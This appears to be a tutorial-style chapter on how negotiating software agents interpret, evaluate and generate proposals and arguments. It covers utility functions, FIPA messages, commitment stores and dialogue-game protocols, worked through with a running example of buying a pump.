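# How negotiating agents interpret, evaluate and generate arguments

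## Negotiating with proposals alone and with arguments

Argumentation-based negotiation is a form of automated negotiation in which software agents exchange claims, reasons, threats and promises as well as offers. A software agent is a program that acts on its own to meet objectives set by its designer or owner, such as buying parts for a factory or renting network capacity. Since the 1980s, researchers have worked on agents that argue, at first with logic and hand-written rules and more recently with large language models. Most current research still concerns agents that exchange only proposals, according to *MiCRO for Multilateral Negotiations* (2025). An arguing agent has to do everything these agents do and more, so they are the natural place to begin.

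*Argumentation-based negotiation* (Rahwan, Ramchurn and colleagues, 2004) defines negotiation as an interaction between agents with "conflicting interests and a desire to cooperate" who try to agree on how to divide scarce resources. Resources here include goods, services, time, money, or anything else an agent needs to achieve something.

### Issues, proposals and utility

Suppose a factory's purchasing agent has to buy a pump. Buyer and seller must agree on the price and the number of days until delivery. Each of these is an *issue*, and each issue has a set of possible values. A *proposal* is a deal that one agent offers the other, and it names a value for some or all of the issues. Rahwan and colleagues give an example of an incomplete proposal, with a price of £10, high quality, and a question mark in place of the cancellation penalty.

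*Automated Negotiation* (Jennings, Faratin and colleagues, 2001) describes negotiation as a search through the space of all possible deals, with one dimension for each issue. Each agent would accept the deals in some region of that space, and the search succeeds when the agents find a deal that lies in both regions. Neither agent can normally see the other's region, and the two regions may not overlap.

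To compare deals an agent needs a *utility function*, a rule that gives each possible deal a number for how good it is for that agent. The usual form is a weighted sum, which Vente, Kimmig and colleagues (2020), in *The current state of automated negotiation theory*, write in essentially this way:

u(ω) = w₁e₁(ω₁) + w₂e₂(ω₂) + … + wₙeₙ(ωₙ)

Here ω is a proposal over n issues, eᵢ is the score for the value that the proposal names on issue i, and wᵢ is the weight of that issue. The weights add up to 1. For the pump, the buyer's function is

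U = 0.5p + 0.3m + 0.2d

The price score p is (1000 − price)/400, so a price of 600 euros scores 1 and a price of 1,000 euros scores 0. The delivery score d is (10 − days)/10. The middle term, m, scores a fact about the pump on sale rather than something the two sides bargain over. It is 1 if the pump's housing has a protective coating and 0.4 if it has none. The weights determine how much of one term makes up for a change in another. Delivery a day faster adds 0.02, as much as 16 euros off the price. A pump that certainly has the coating is worth 144 euros more to this buyer than one that certainly lacks it.

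Adding up separate scores keeps the arithmetic easy but limits the preferences the function can express. For example, it cannot represent a buyer who cares about fast delivery only when the price is low, because each score is calculated independently of the others. Researchers mostly accept this limitation. *Personalized Affective Perception via Continual Learning in Human-Agent Negotiation* (2026), which studies agents that bargain with people, still gives both sides a linear additive function of this kind.

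An agent also needs a *reservation value*, the lowest utility at which it still prefers a deal to walking away. The pump buyer's reservation value is 0.60. A buyer with a good second supplier would set it higher than one without.

### Taking turns

Two agents that trade only proposals usually follow the *alternating offers protocol*. A protocol is the set of rules for who may send which message at each point. ANAC's *Automated Negotiation League (ANL) 2026* (2026), the guide to one league of an international tournament for negotiating agents, states the rules briefly. One agent opens with an offer. The other accepts it, makes a counter-offer, or walks away, and a counter-offer cancels the offer before it. The agents take turns until one accepts or leaves, or until a fixed number of rounds has passed. Without an agreement, each agent receives its own reservation value. Each agent knows its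 own utility function and reservation value but not its opponent's.

In 1982 the economist Ariel Rubinstein analysed bargaining by alternating offers. As *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) recounts, he showed that when both sides lose something by delay, the game has a single equilibrium, meaning one pair of strategies from which neither side gains by departing at any turn. His bargainers know each other's preferences, but software agents that represent competing firms do not. In *Negotiation Decision Functions for Autonomous Agents*, Faratin, Sierra and Jennings concluded that an agent cannot optimise a function it does not know, so they used rules of thumb instead.

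### The loop of a proposal-only agent

A *proposal-only agent* can make, accept or reject offers, or leave the negotiation, and it judges offers by a fixed utility function. When a message arrives, the agent parses it, which involves little more than distinguishing offers from acceptances and rejections and reading the values. It may store the offer. Then it computes the offer's utility, decides on a reply, and formats it as the protocol requires.

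Faratin and colleagues give an exact rule for responding to an offer. If the agent's deadline has passed, it rejects the offer. Otherwise, it works out the counter-offer it would send next and scores both offers with its own function. It accepts the incoming offer if that scores higher, and sends the counter-offer if not. So an agent that is about to ask for a deal worth 0.70 to itself will turn down an offer worth 0.65, even when its reservation value is only 0.60. Some rounds later, its own next request may have fallen to 0.64, and it will then accept the same offer, which it still values at 0.65.

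Everything then depends on how fast the requests sink. Faratin and colleagues let this vary with the time left, with other scarce resources, or with the opponent's recent concessions, and an agent can mix these tactics by giving each a weight. In one version of the time-based tactic, a buyer who starts at the bottom of its price range bids

lowest price + (t/T)^(1/β) × (highest price − lowest price)

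at time t before a deadline T. The number β sets the temper of the bargaining. Take a buyer prepared to bid from 100 to 200 euros. Halfway to the deadline it bids about 103 euros if β is 0.2, 150 euros if β is 1, and about 187 euros if β is 5.

Agents of this type still compete. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (2026) describes a tournament that included both language-model negotiators and a rule-based agent. The rule-based agent accepts any offer above a threshold, which it lowers as its turns run out, and otherwise counters with steadily smaller concessions. On its last turn, it accepts any offer above its floor.

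Agents that exchange only proposals can still learn about each other. A rejection suggests that the other side dislikes some value in the offer, and a counter-offer suggests which values it likes. From these hints an agent can build an *opponent model*, an estimate of what the other side believes and wants. But the hints are indirect, and an opponent can fake them. In the 2026 league, agents competed at both reading and faking such hints. The league's guide gives the example of Anna and Bart, who are dividing a basket of fruit. Anna likes cherries best and bananas least, and she knows that Bart loves bananas. If she pretends to want the bananas too, she can "give them up" in return for the cherries and the apples, and Bart thinks he has done well. In the tournament, two agents scored on the deal they reached and also split an extra point according to how accurately each had estimated the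 other's utility function. An agent therefore gained by misleading its opponent through its bids alone.

### What a fixed utility function takes for granted

The loop works well if the agent's preferences are known, correct and fixed before bargaining starts. Rahwan and colleagues base their case for using arguments on the ways these assumptions fail.

For this purpose, an agent knows its preferences if it can compare any two deals. That is easy when the deals are telephone tariffs and the agent wants the lowest charge per minute, but much harder in a pay dispute. The agent may lack relevant information or the time to process it. It may have no settled view of a product that is new to it, or its preferences may be inconsistent. Sometimes the value of a deal depends on what others do, as the value of a fax machine depends on who else owns one. Somebody also has to supply the numbers used to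 compare deals. Jennings and colleagues observe that people find it extremely hard to state consistent preferences over outcomes, and nearly twenty years later Vente and colleagues still list the difficulty of getting preferences from users among the main obstacles to wider adoption.

An agent's preferences can also be definite but mistaken. Rahwan and colleagues describe a car-buying agent that values one brand highly because it believes the brand makes safer cars. If the belief is false, the agent's utility function is wrong about what it would gain from the purchase, and the agent will bargain competently for the wrong car. Exchanging offers is unlikely to reveal the error, because an offer specifies a brand and a price but includes no information about crash tests.

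The assumption that preferences stay fixed follows partly from the protocol. Rahwan and colleagues argue that a rational agent changes its preferences when it receives new information, and that traditional protocols give the other side no way to supply any. The agent may still revise its valuations when it notices changes in its surroundings, such as a fall in customer demand, but it cannot learn from the other side, which often knows the most about the goods.

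A trade-union dispute from earlier work by Katia Sycara shows how exchanging proposals without arguments affects bargaining. Management's agent offers a modified pension plan. The union's agent refuses because the offer doesn't include shorter working hours, but it doesn't give this reason. Management's agent then reasonably devises a different pension plan, which doesn't address the union's objection. If the union's agent could explain the objection, management could stop redesigning pensions and look for a way to reduce the workload.

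Jennings and colleagues describe the same trouble in general terms. After a bare rejection, the proposer does not know why the offer failed, how close the two sides are, or in which direction to move. They compare two remedies, critiques and counter-offers. In a *critique*, the responder comments on parts of the offer, for instance by approving the price but objecting that delivery would come too late. This can rule out a whole range of possible deals at once. A counter-offer is less explicit, but it shows the proposer specific deals that the other side would like.

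Proposal-only agents would have rescued the union talks with a counter-offer if working hours were already one of the issues, because management would have understood a proposal for shorter hours. If the protocol covers only pensions and pay, no legal proposal can mention hours, and somebody has to argue for adding them. A counter-offer also doesn't help the car buyer, because revealing what one agent wants cannot show another that its own reason for wanting something is bad.

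### What an arguing agent adds

Rahwan and colleagues define an argument as any piece of information that may justify an agent's own stance or influence another agent's stance. This definition includes threats and promises. Logicians usually use the word only for a claim and the reasons given for it, and the narrower use is more convenient here because an agent has to handle reasons and threats quite differently. An employee who asks for a large rise and lists the year's achievements gives the manager grounds to think the request is fair. A manager who promises a rise if the staff meet a deadline doesn't change their view of the project, but does change what they get for agreeing.

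Such messages can be added to alternating offers without replacing them. ANAC's *Call for Submissions* (2026) describes a league in which agents bargain with people under the unchanged protocol and can attach text to an offer to give context or persuade. ANAC (2026) lists this league for 2027 alongside the one for agents that negotiate with other agents.

The agent itself needs more parts, however. Rahwan and colleagues start from four abilities that any negotiating agent has: it interprets messages, evaluates proposals, generates proposals and generates messages. An arguing agent must also do the following:

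- evaluate incoming arguments and update its mental state, meaning its beliefs, goals and preferences
- generate arguments that it could send
- select one of them.

Arguments also change the order in which an agent works. In the model of Rahwan and colleagues, an argument goes first to the evaluation component, which may alter what the agent believes about itself, its surroundings or its counterpart. The agent then scores the proposal and rescores the stored ones, since an offer it refused earlier may now be acceptable. After deciding on a reply, the agent considers whether to include an argument, such as a critique to explain a rejection. If several arguments would serve, such as a threat and an appeal to the counterpart's interests, the selection component chooses between them. The model is a conceptual scheme, and a working agent may merge the parts or run them in another order.

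Vente and colleagues divide the additional work of handling arguments into message interpretation, message evaluation, message generation (which includes deciding whether to argue) and belief revision. An agent can directly score a proposal such as "propose(yes,yes,no,4,3,no)". If it receives "assert(isAlly,A,B)", a claim that agents A and B are allies, it must first recognise the message as an assertion, then decide whether to accept it, and then work out what follows and how much that matters. Vente and colleagues call belief revision "not technically necessary". Without it, an agent could still respond to a threat, for instance by comparing the outcomes of giving in and of refusing, but it could hardly respond to evidence.

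| Step | Proposal-only agent | Arguing agent |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretation | Tells offers, acceptances and rejections apart | Also recognises claims, reasons, threats and promises |
| Evaluation | Computes the utility of an offer | Also judges whether to believe a claim |
| Belief revision | At most, infers preferences from the other side's moves | Updates its beliefs, then scores new and old offers again |
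| Generation | Chooses an acceptance, a rejection or a counter-offer | Also constructs arguments and selects one to send |

Negotiating with arguments takes computing time and design effort. Jennings and colleagues, who favoured the approach, warned of "considerable overheads" and expected arguing agents to remain a small but important class. Only experiments can show whether the better deals justify the added time and effort.

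### The offer for the pump

The seller now offers the pump at 760 euros, with delivery in 4 days. The price score is (1000 − 760)/400 = 0.6, and the delivery score is (10 − 4)/10 = 0.6. The offer contains nothing about the housing, so the buyer has to fall back on its *credence*, the probability it gives to a claim. Its credence that the housing has a coating is 0.2. Weighting the two possible scores by their probabilities gives

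m = 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.52

and the utility of the whole offer is

U = 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.52 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.576

This is below the reservation value of 0.60, so the proposal-only agent rejects the offer. It can counter with 740 euros and the same delivery date, which would make the deal worth 0.601, just enough to accept. But the seller, like management in the pension talks, would see only a buyer who wants a lower price, and could not know that doubt about the housing had lowered the score. A claim about the coating could change the buyer's answer.

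## Parsing a formal message and recording its commitments

The seller could answer the buyer's doubt about the coating in ordinary English or in a formal message, which is written in an artificial language with a fixed grammar. Formal messages are easier to interpret, but the buyer's agent still receives only a string of characters. Before judging whether the claim is true, the agent has to establish who is speaking, what kind of act the message performs, what it is about, and whether the rules allow it at this point.

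### From a string to a record

The claim "assert(isAlly,A,B)" and the offer "propose(yes,yes,no,4,3,no)", both from Vente and colleagues, are different kinds of message. Each kind may have its own symbols and grammar, so an agent has to identify the kind before it can read the rest of the message.

The word that gives the kind of act, here "assert" or "propose", is the *performative*. The *content* is what the act is about, and the *envelope* holds delivery details such as the sender's name. An *ontology* is a shared list of terms with their meanings. Agent A, on receiving the two strings from agent B, could process them like this:

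| Step | assert(isAlly,A,B) | propose(yes,yes,no,4,3,no) |
|---|---|---|
| Split the characters into tokens | "assert", "isAlly", "A", "B" and punctuation | "propose", six values and punctuation |
| Check the grammar | A relation must follow "assert", then the things it relates | One value per issue must follow "propose" |
| Separate envelope, performative and content | Sender B; assert; isAlly(A,B) | Sender B; propose; a list of six values |
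| Look up the terms | "isAlly" relates two agents, and A and B are agents | Each position in the list stands for a known issue |
| Check the protocol | May B make a claim now? | Is it B's turn, and may B still offer this deal? |
| Store the result | A claim, under B's name | An offer, ready for scoring |

Vente and colleagues describe the outcome for the assertion as a record that B asserts that A and B are allies. But A and B appear in the string only as the parties to the supposed alliance, and a third agent, C, could send the same string, so the speaker's name has to come from the envelope. The speaker's identity matters in a negotiation because B may make the claim hoping for favourable treatment from A, whereas C may be complaining that A and B are working together.

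The values in the offer have no labels, so the two agents must agree beforehand on the order of the issues. Suppose the fourth value is the number of days until delivery and the fifth is the number of years of guarantee. An agent that swaps them will read an offer of four days and three years as three days and four years. The grammar check won't catch the mistake, because both values are whole numbers of a sensible size, and the agent will compute the utility of the wrong deal. McBurney, van Eijk and colleagues (2002), in *A Dialogue Game Protocol for Agent Purchase Negotiations*, avoid this by putting a label before each value. Their example of a red Mazda for sale is the list (00MX3, colour, red, top speed, 140, price, 20000). With labels, the order of the issues no longer matters, but the message is longer and both agents must still mean the same thing by "top speed".

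An agent can also store a claim without believing it. *Reaching agreements through argumentation* (Kraus, Sycara and Evenchik, 1998) describes agents designed for settings in which others may lie. In this model, even an informative message changes an agent's beliefs only if the agent evaluates it and decides to add its content. After the last step in the table, then, A's record contains B's claim about an alliance, but A's beliefs about the alliance have not changed.

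A proposal-only agent needs no entry for "isAlly", since no legal message could contain the word.

### The seller's claim about the coating

Suppose the seller now claims that the pump's housing has a protective coating and cites a laboratory certificate in support. The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents, or FIPA, an organisation of companies and universities, published a standard for the layout of such messages. The format of FIPA (2002) has thirteen fields. With eight of them filled in, the seller's message might read:

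```
performative:     inform
sender:           seller
receiver:         buyer
content:          coated(pump40) and supports(cert212, coated(pump40))
language:         simple-logic
ontology:         pump-trade
protocol:         purchase-with-reasons
conversation-id:  pump40-sale
```

The "language" field names the *content language*, in which the subject matter is expressed, so that the buyer's agent can apply the right grammar. The ontology defines "coated" and "supports". The last two fields identify the rules in force and the negotiation the message belongs to, since the agent may be buying from several sellers at once.

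The performative is the only compulsory part of a FIPA message. An agent may even omit its own name to remain anonymous. The buyer could parse an anonymous message about the coating but could not hold any agent to its contents.

From the content, the buyer's agent should extract two claims and a link between them:

- The seller claims that pump 40 has the coating.
- The seller claims that certificate 212 supports this.
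- The certificate is the seller's reason for the claim about the coating.

Keeping these separate is useful because the buyer may later find that the certificate belongs to another model. That would remove the support without showing that the housing is bare. An agent that stored the whole content as one block could only accept or reject all of it.

If the buyer's agent doesn't recognise the ontology "pump-trade", it can reply with FIPA's "not-understood" message and give the reason. But a misunderstanding can go unnoticed when both agents' ontologies include a word and define it differently. The seller's ontology might count a coat of paint as a coating, while the buyer's requires a coating to protect against corrosion. *Toolsuite for Implementing Multiagent Systems Based on Communication Protocols* (Chopra, Christie and Singh, 2025) gives the example of a "quote", which may be the last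 price at which something traded on an exchange or an offer to sell. A buyer that mistakes the last traded price for an offer will try to accept an offer that doesn't exist.

If all goes well, the buyer's agent now has a correct record of what the seller claimed. Its credence that the housing has a coating is still 0.2, and the offer at 760 euros is still worth 0.576.

### Speech acts and standard languages

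The separation of performative from content comes from the philosophy of language. John Austin and his student John Searle treated an utterance as a *speech act*, an act that changes the world in some way, as well as a description that may be true or false. Chopra and Singh (2012), in *Agent Communication*, illustrate the separation with the sentence "the door is open". The content is the same whether a speaker informs somebody that the door is open, requests that it be open, or promises that it will be.

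The effect of a message can depend as much on who sends it as on its words. Chopra, Christie and Singh point out that when a football referee says "foul", it is a foul and the state of the game changes, whereas a player shouting the same word changes nothing. A negotiating agent likewise has to check whether the sender has the standing to perform the act, since only the seller can commit the seller to a price.

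Researchers built two widely known agent languages on these ideas. The Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language (KQML) treats each agent as a store of knowledge that others can query. Agents can also tell each other facts and give each other goals to achieve. Its successor, FIPA's Agent Communication Language (FIPA ACL), has a library of 22 acts, each of which FIPA (2002) defines in ordinary words and in logic.

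Several of these acts suit bargaining. In FIPA's running example, one agent calls for proposals to sell 50 boxes of plums at a price below 10, and another proposes to sell them for 5 dollars. Other acts accept or reject a proposal. But the library has no act for threatening, promising or giving an argument. Rahwan and colleagues add that an agent cannot announce that it wants to enter or leave a negotiation, or ask for the reasons behind a claim.

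They also list explicit critiques of a proposal among the gaps, which is a little too harsh. FIPA's act for rejecting a proposal can include a reason, and the accompanying example rejects the plums because the price is too high. The union's agent in the pension dispute could have used this act to mention working hours. However, the act's logical definition requires only that the sender believes the reason is true, not that the reason caused the rejection.

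Designers can work around the missing acts by putting the extra meaning into the content, as the seller did with "supports". But this meaning then lies outside the standard, as Rahwan and colleagues observe. One company might write supports(x,y) and another because(y,x). Both would conform to FIPA, but neither company's agents would understand the other's arguments. Chopra and Singh say that in practice developers do add undocumented layers of meaning to the standard acts. Chopra and Singh would rather drop the fixed list and let each application define its own acts. Chopra and colleagues now call the FIPA approach long outdated, and some recent agent protocols carry free text.

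### A request that may be a threat

A missing performative can leave a message with two opposite meanings. Rahwan and colleagues show this with a request from the framework of Kraus and colleagues:

Request(j, i, Do(i, α), Do(i, α) → Do(j, β))

Here Do(i, α) means that agent i performs action α, and the arrow means "if … then". Agent j asks i to do α and argues that if i does, j will do β. The same symbols express a promise of a reward if i wants β, or a threat if i would hate β. Such a threat may deter i from doing α.

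Suppose the seller writes that if the buyer orders the pump, the seller's own engineer will come and install it. A factory without a fitter would welcome this, but one that keeps competitors' suppliers out of its workshop would hesitate to order. The parser produces the same record in both cases, and the buyer can't tell from it which reaction the seller expected.

The printer example in *Reaching agreements through argumentation* has a slightly different form. Agent a asks b to let it use b's printer at time t₁, and says that otherwise it will break the printer at time t₂:

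Request([t₁, Do(b, let.use.printer)], ¬[t₁, Do(b, let.use.printer)] → [t₂, Do(a, break.printer)])

The sign ¬ means "not", so the consequence now follows a refusal. This form alone does not identify a threat, because an offer of an alternative can have the same grammar. A parser that labelled every "if you do not" as a threat would classify the printer's message correctly, but it would misclassify the message of a seller who asks for an order with delivery in four days and adds that, if the buyer does not want this, it will deliver in ten days at a lower price.

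Other designers have added performatives to remove the doubt. Rahwan and colleagues cite two frameworks, by Carles Sierra and colleagues and by Sarvapali Ramchurn and colleagues, that have separate "threaten" and "promise" acts. The message includes the kind of act, so the receiving agent no longer has to guess it from the other side's presumed view of β. The agent can record a promise as something to claim later and a threat as something to guard against.

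The label shows only how the speaker presents the act. A speaker may threaten something the hearer would welcome by mistake, or call a threat a promise to mislead the hearer. The hearer still has to consult its own preferences to determine how much it values β.

### What a speaker takes on by informing

"Inform" looks like the simplest act of all, yet researchers disagree about what it means. FIPA defines it by the speaker's state of mind. An agent that informs another of a proposition must believe the proposition and must intend the receiver to believe it too. It must also not already believe that the receiver has any knowledge of the matter. In FIPA's notation, the conditions on the sender's beliefs are

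Bᵢφ ∧ ¬Bᵢ(Bifⱼφ ∨ Uifⱼφ)

The sender is i, the receiver is j, and φ is the proposition. Bᵢφ means that i believes φ. The part in brackets means that j believes φ is true or false, or at least thinks one is more likely. The formula therefore requires that i believes φ and does not believe that j already has a view on it.

In the pump example, this has the odd result that the seller's choice of performative depends on what it believes about the buyer's beliefs, even though the fact about the pump stays the same. If the seller has no idea what the buyer thinks about the housing, it should use "inform". If it knew that the buyer thinks a coating unlikely, as the buyer in fact does, it would have to use "disconfirm" and deny that the housing is bare. If it believed that the buyer thought a coating likely but wasn't sure, the correct act would be "confirm".

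The third condition also rules out some useful messages. Suppose the two sides settle on 750 euros and the seller wants to restate the price for the record. Under FIPA's definition, the seller may not inform the buyer of the price, because the seller knows that the buyer already knows it.

An account of this kind is a *mental* (or mentalist) semantics, because it explains messages through beliefs and intentions. Munindar Singh, its most persistent critic, objects in *A Social Semantics for Agent Communication Languages* that most applications involve independent agents built in different ways, whose beliefs and intentions nobody can determine in a uniform way. If the seller's agent is a competitor's private program, the buyer cannot inspect it to see whether it believes what it wrote about the coating. If no one can tell whether an agent has met the conditions for "inform", the standard cannot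 settle a dispute about whether the agent used the act properly.

FIPA conceded part of this at the time. In an annex to its library, it acknowledged that testing whether an agent conforms to the logical definitions was an unsolved problem, and left it to further work. In a footnote, it accepted that an agent might sometimes not want to be sincere, for instance to protect confidential information, but it put such cases outside the scope of the standard, although they are not unusual in bargaining.

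Singh's alternative is a *social* semantics, in which a message changes what the speaker owes to others. When the seller informs the buyer that the housing has a coating, the seller becomes publicly answerable for that claim, whatever it privately thinks. Chopra and colleagues explain offers in the same way. A seller's offer creates a commitment, which becomes a commitment to supply the goods if the buyer accepts. Accepting also commits the buyer to pay the price. FIPA, by contrast, defines a proposal as a special case of "inform", in which the proposer reports that it will intend to perform the action once the other side wants it and certain conditions hold. A seller that makes a sincere proposal and changes its mind the next day does not violate this definition.

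One reply to the objection about private beliefs is that FIPA does not require the receiver to verify anything. An "inform" entitles the receiver to believe that the sender believes the proposition. Whether the receiver also believes the proposition itself depends on how far it trusts the sender's sincerity and reliability. Where one organisation builds all the agents, it can also look up their beliefs directly, because they are stored in a data structure it designed. The buyer also has good reason to care what the seller believes, because it cannot judge how likely the claim about the coating is to be true just from knowing that the seller is answerable for it.

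The reply is sound for agents inside one company, and it is right that a listener needs some estimate of the speaker's beliefs. But mental conditions still don't work as rules between competitors, because an outsider must be able to decide whether a message was legal from the transcript alone. McBurney and colleagues want their protocol to refer only to what agents observably do, on the grounds that a clever enough agent can fake any condition about its state of mind. They describe the agents' private decision-making separately.

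Even they don't quite keep to it, because their rule for opening a dialogue requires the speaker to have a potential need for the product, or to be willing to sell it or give advice about it. A firm that joined only to learn its rivals' prices would break this rule, but nobody could tell from its messages.

### Keeping the record straight

A *commitment store* is a public record of what each agent has claimed or promised, kept so that agents can be held to what they have said. The philosopher Charles Hamblin introduced the idea in 1970 for dialogues about what is true. He insisted that an entry in the store need not reflect what the speaker believes.

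Rahwan and colleagues explain that an entry in a commitment store affects what the agent may or must do next, whereas a log lists the messages in the order they came. An agent that asserts a claim may have to defend it if challenged, give evidence for it, and refrain from denying it. After the seller's message about the pump, the seller's store contains the claim about the coating. If the buyer asks for proof, the seller must answer. If the seller later writes that the housing is bare, a program that enforces the rules can block the message or require the seller to withdraw the earlier claim first.

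Negotiators also commit themselves to actions, such as delivering a pump by Friday. In Leila Amgoud and Simon Parsons's dialogue system, accepting a request for an action adds that action to the accepting agent's public store. Marco Colombetti proposed a conditional entry for the requester, called a pre-commitment, which binds the requester if the other side accepts.

Withdrawing a commitment is harder to regulate than making one. Suppose the seller has argued that the housing has a coating and that the pump will therefore last ten years in salt water. The laboratory then reports that it tested the wrong pump, and the seller withdraws the claim about the coating. Under one rule that Rahwan and colleagues describe, the seller must also withdraw everything it deduced from that claim, including the claim that the pump will last ten years. This rule keeps the store consistent, but it requires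 the store to record which claims were deduced from which. That is another reason for the buyer's parser to keep claims and reasons separate.

The same leniency would be a bad idea for promises, because buyers couldn't rely on a promise to deliver if the seller could freely withdraw it. But a rule that never allowed withdrawal would punish honest mistakes. Rahwan and colleagues found very little work on when a negotiating agent should be able to withdraw a commitment, and thought that commitments to exchange resources might need different rules from commitments to claims.

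McBurney and colleagues avoid much of the difficulty by letting agents make both non-binding and binding statements. A seller can announce that it is "willing to sell" an option, which gives the buyer useful information without binding anyone, so there is no commitment to retract. Only "agree to sell" creates an irrevocable commitment.

### One rule from a purchase dialogue

The protocol of McBurney and colleagues is a *dialogue game*, a set of rules that treats each message as a move and defines when an agent may make it and what follows. Each move has a rule in the same format. The move by which a buyer commits itself is

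agree_to_buy(buyer, audience, seller, options)

Its rule runs as follows, in slightly simplified words:

- **Preconditions:** for every option in the set, somebody must already have announced, to an audience that included this buyer, that this seller was willing to sell it.
- **Meaning:** the buyer tells the audience that it commits itself to buying one of each of the options from the seller.
- **Response:** if the seller is willing to sell some or all of them, it may answer with agree_to_sell.
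- **Information store:** no change.
- **Commitment store:** for each option, the protocol adds an entry to the buyer's store with the audience, the seller and the option.

The information store in this list is a separate record of what agents have said they would like to buy or would be willing to sell, without committing themselves to doing either.

In the pump example, the seller has announced that it is willing to sell at 760 euros with delivery in four days, but the buyer would like to pay 740. The buyer cannot use agree_to_buy at 740 yet, because no one has offered that option. It has to use a softer move, desire_to_buy, which puts its wish in the information store, and then wait for the seller to announce the lower price. If the seller does, the buyer can agree, and the entry (audience, seller, pump at 740 euros in four days) goes into its commitment store.

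From then on, another rule prevents the buyer from refusing to buy that option from that seller. The seller "may" respond, but the rule for agree_to_buy sets no deadline, so for a while only the buyer is committed. This matters when a buyer with a second supplier in mind is deciding whether to use the move.

A program can check all of this from the transcript by looking for an earlier announcement with the same option and the right audience, without examining what either agent thinks. The protocol can also cover the coating to a limited extent. A buyer that asks for information may attach a condition, such as that the housing must have a coating, and any options the seller lists in reply must meet it. If "coating, yes" is one of the labelled values, the program can verify that the seller's list contains it, but not that the pump actually has a coating.

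As Rahwan and colleagues note, the game has no moves for requesting, giving or challenging an argument. The seller could state that the pump has a coating, but would have no proper move for offering the certificate as support. A protocol for full argumentation needs more moves, each with its own preconditions and effects, so the program that checks every message against the history has more to check.

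### Will the talks end, and in a deal?

Once a protocol has a dozen or more moves, its designer can easily overlook a sequence that reaches a dead end. Recent software can find some of these faults before any agent runs. Chopra and colleagues describe a small purchase protocol that starts with a buyer requesting an item. The buyer may then pay and the seller may ship, in either order or at the same time. These three messages allow twelve complete sequences of sending and receiving. Their tool detects that the twelve are equivalent for its purposes and checks only one, in about a thousandth of a second.

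The tool tests whether a protocol is *safe*, meaning that no run can give the same item of information two values, and *live*, meaning that every run can still finish. In a deliberately faulty version of the protocol, the shipment message and the payment message can both set the value of "paid", and no message sets the delivery status. The tool reports both faults and gives a sequence of messages that leads to each.

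The same researchers also move the protocol check out of the agent's own reasoning and into an adapter that sits between the agent and the network. The adapter stores every message the agent has sent or received, and uses the protocol to work out which messages the agent could legally send next. It gives the agent these messages as forms with some of the values already filled in. The agent still has to judge what to say by deciding which forms to complete.

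A protocol is live if it *can* reach completion, but no protocol can make a reluctant buyer pay. A seller that has shipped the goods and received no money cannot tell whether the payment message got lost or the buyer never sent it. In the example, the seller's agent is programmed to send a reminder once a day, up to five times.

Arguments make it harder to ensure that talks end. Two agents can go on forever if one keeps asking the same question, so Amgoud and Parsons forbid agents to repeat a message exactly. This is enough if they exchange only offers. With whole-euro prices from 600 to 1,000 and delivery in one to ten days, there are 4,010 possible proposals for the pump, so two agents that never repeat themselves will run out after at most 8,020 messages. Reasons have no such limit. The seller can support its claim with a certificate, the certificate with the laboratory's accreditation,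 and the accreditation with a further reason, and so on, without ever repeating a message.

Paolo Torroni proved an upper limit on the number of messages for one system of arguing agents. His proof relies on the logic those agents use, and Rahwan and colleagues doubted that it would apply to protocols whose agents reason in other ways. Some early systems had no rule for ending a dialogue, so it formally stayed open even after the agents had agreed or failed to agree.

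In *Logic for Negotiation*, Wooldridge and Parsons distinguish two problems. The *success problem* is to determine whether the agents have reached agreement, given the messages they have exchanged so far. The *guaranteed success problem* is to determine whether a protocol ensures that they will. The second is harder because a program has to consider every history of messages that the protocol permits, rather than just one, and the number of histories grows very quickly with the number of moves and the richness of the content.

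Michael Wooldridge and Simon Parsons studied how the difficulty of the guaranteed success problem depends on the language the agents use. In work from 2000 that Rahwan and colleagues report, they showed that the problem is provably intractable for a language like FIPA's, meaning that no method can solve every instance in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the protocol. This is a worst-case result, so a designer may still be able to settle the question for a small protocol. Sometimes the answer is trivial, as when either side may walk away at any time and agreement is therefore not guaranteed.

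In most negotiations, guaranteeing agreement would be undesirable anyway. If the lowest price the seller can accept is above the highest the buyer can pay, a protocol that always produced a deal would force at least one of them to accept less than its reservation value. A limit on the number of rounds is easier to enforce and leaves both sides free to refuse.

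## Interpreting messages written in ordinary language

Unlike a formal message, an English sentence usually has no performative. The receiving agent has to infer from the wording what the speaker is doing, what the sentence is about, and what, if anything, the speaker has committed to. One sentence can also contain an offer, a reason for it and a threat, and the agent has to separate them before it can respond sensibly.

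### One sentence about the pump

Suppose the buyer has asked for a price of 740 euros. On a Wednesday, the seller replies:

> The housing has a protective coating, as certificate 212 shows, so I'm staying at 760 euros with delivery in four days, and if you haven't ordered by Friday I'll sell the pump to someone else.

The buyer's agent should get six entries out of this:

| Words | Act | Entry in the record |
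|---|---|---|
| "The housing has a protective coating" | Claim | Pump 40 has the coating |
| "as certificate 212 shows" | Reason | The certificate supports the claim about the coating |
| "so" | Reason | The coating justifies the price |
| "I'm staying at 760 euros" | Rejection | The seller refuses 740 euros |
| "760 euros with delivery in four days" | Offer | Price 760, delivery in four days |
| "if you haven't ordered by Friday I'll sell the pump to someone else" | Threat | Without an order by Friday, the seller sells elsewhere |

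Only the word "so" links the coating to the price. An agent that overlooks that word will not see that it has grounds to reopen the price if the certificate turns out to be worthless. The rejection is also easy to miss, because the seller never explicitly refuses anything. An agent that read this sentence without the buyer's earlier request would see only an offer.

Many readers would also conclude from the sentence about Friday that the seller will hold the pump for them until then, but the seller hasn't committed itself to that. If it sells the pump on Thursday, it can truthfully reply that it never promised to wait. A careful agent would record the promise as its own inference, separate from what the seller stated.

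The agent needs to ask whether "in four days" means calendar days or working days. If the buyer orders at once, four calendar days end on Sunday, but four working days end on the following Tuesday, six days away. The longer wait lowers the delivery score from 0.6 to 0.4 and the utility of the offer by 0.04, as much as a price rise of 32 euros would.

Whether this matters depends on what the buyer thinks of the coating. At its present credence of 0.2, the offer is worth less than the reservation value of 0.60 on either reading, so the buyer would not need to ask yet. But if the certificate raised that credence to 0.5, the offer would be worth 0.63 with delivery in four days and 0.59 with delivery in six, and the buyer would accept only on the first reading. So it asks whether the four days include the weekend. The seller replies that they do, and the delivery score stays at 0.6.

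### Separate modules or a single model

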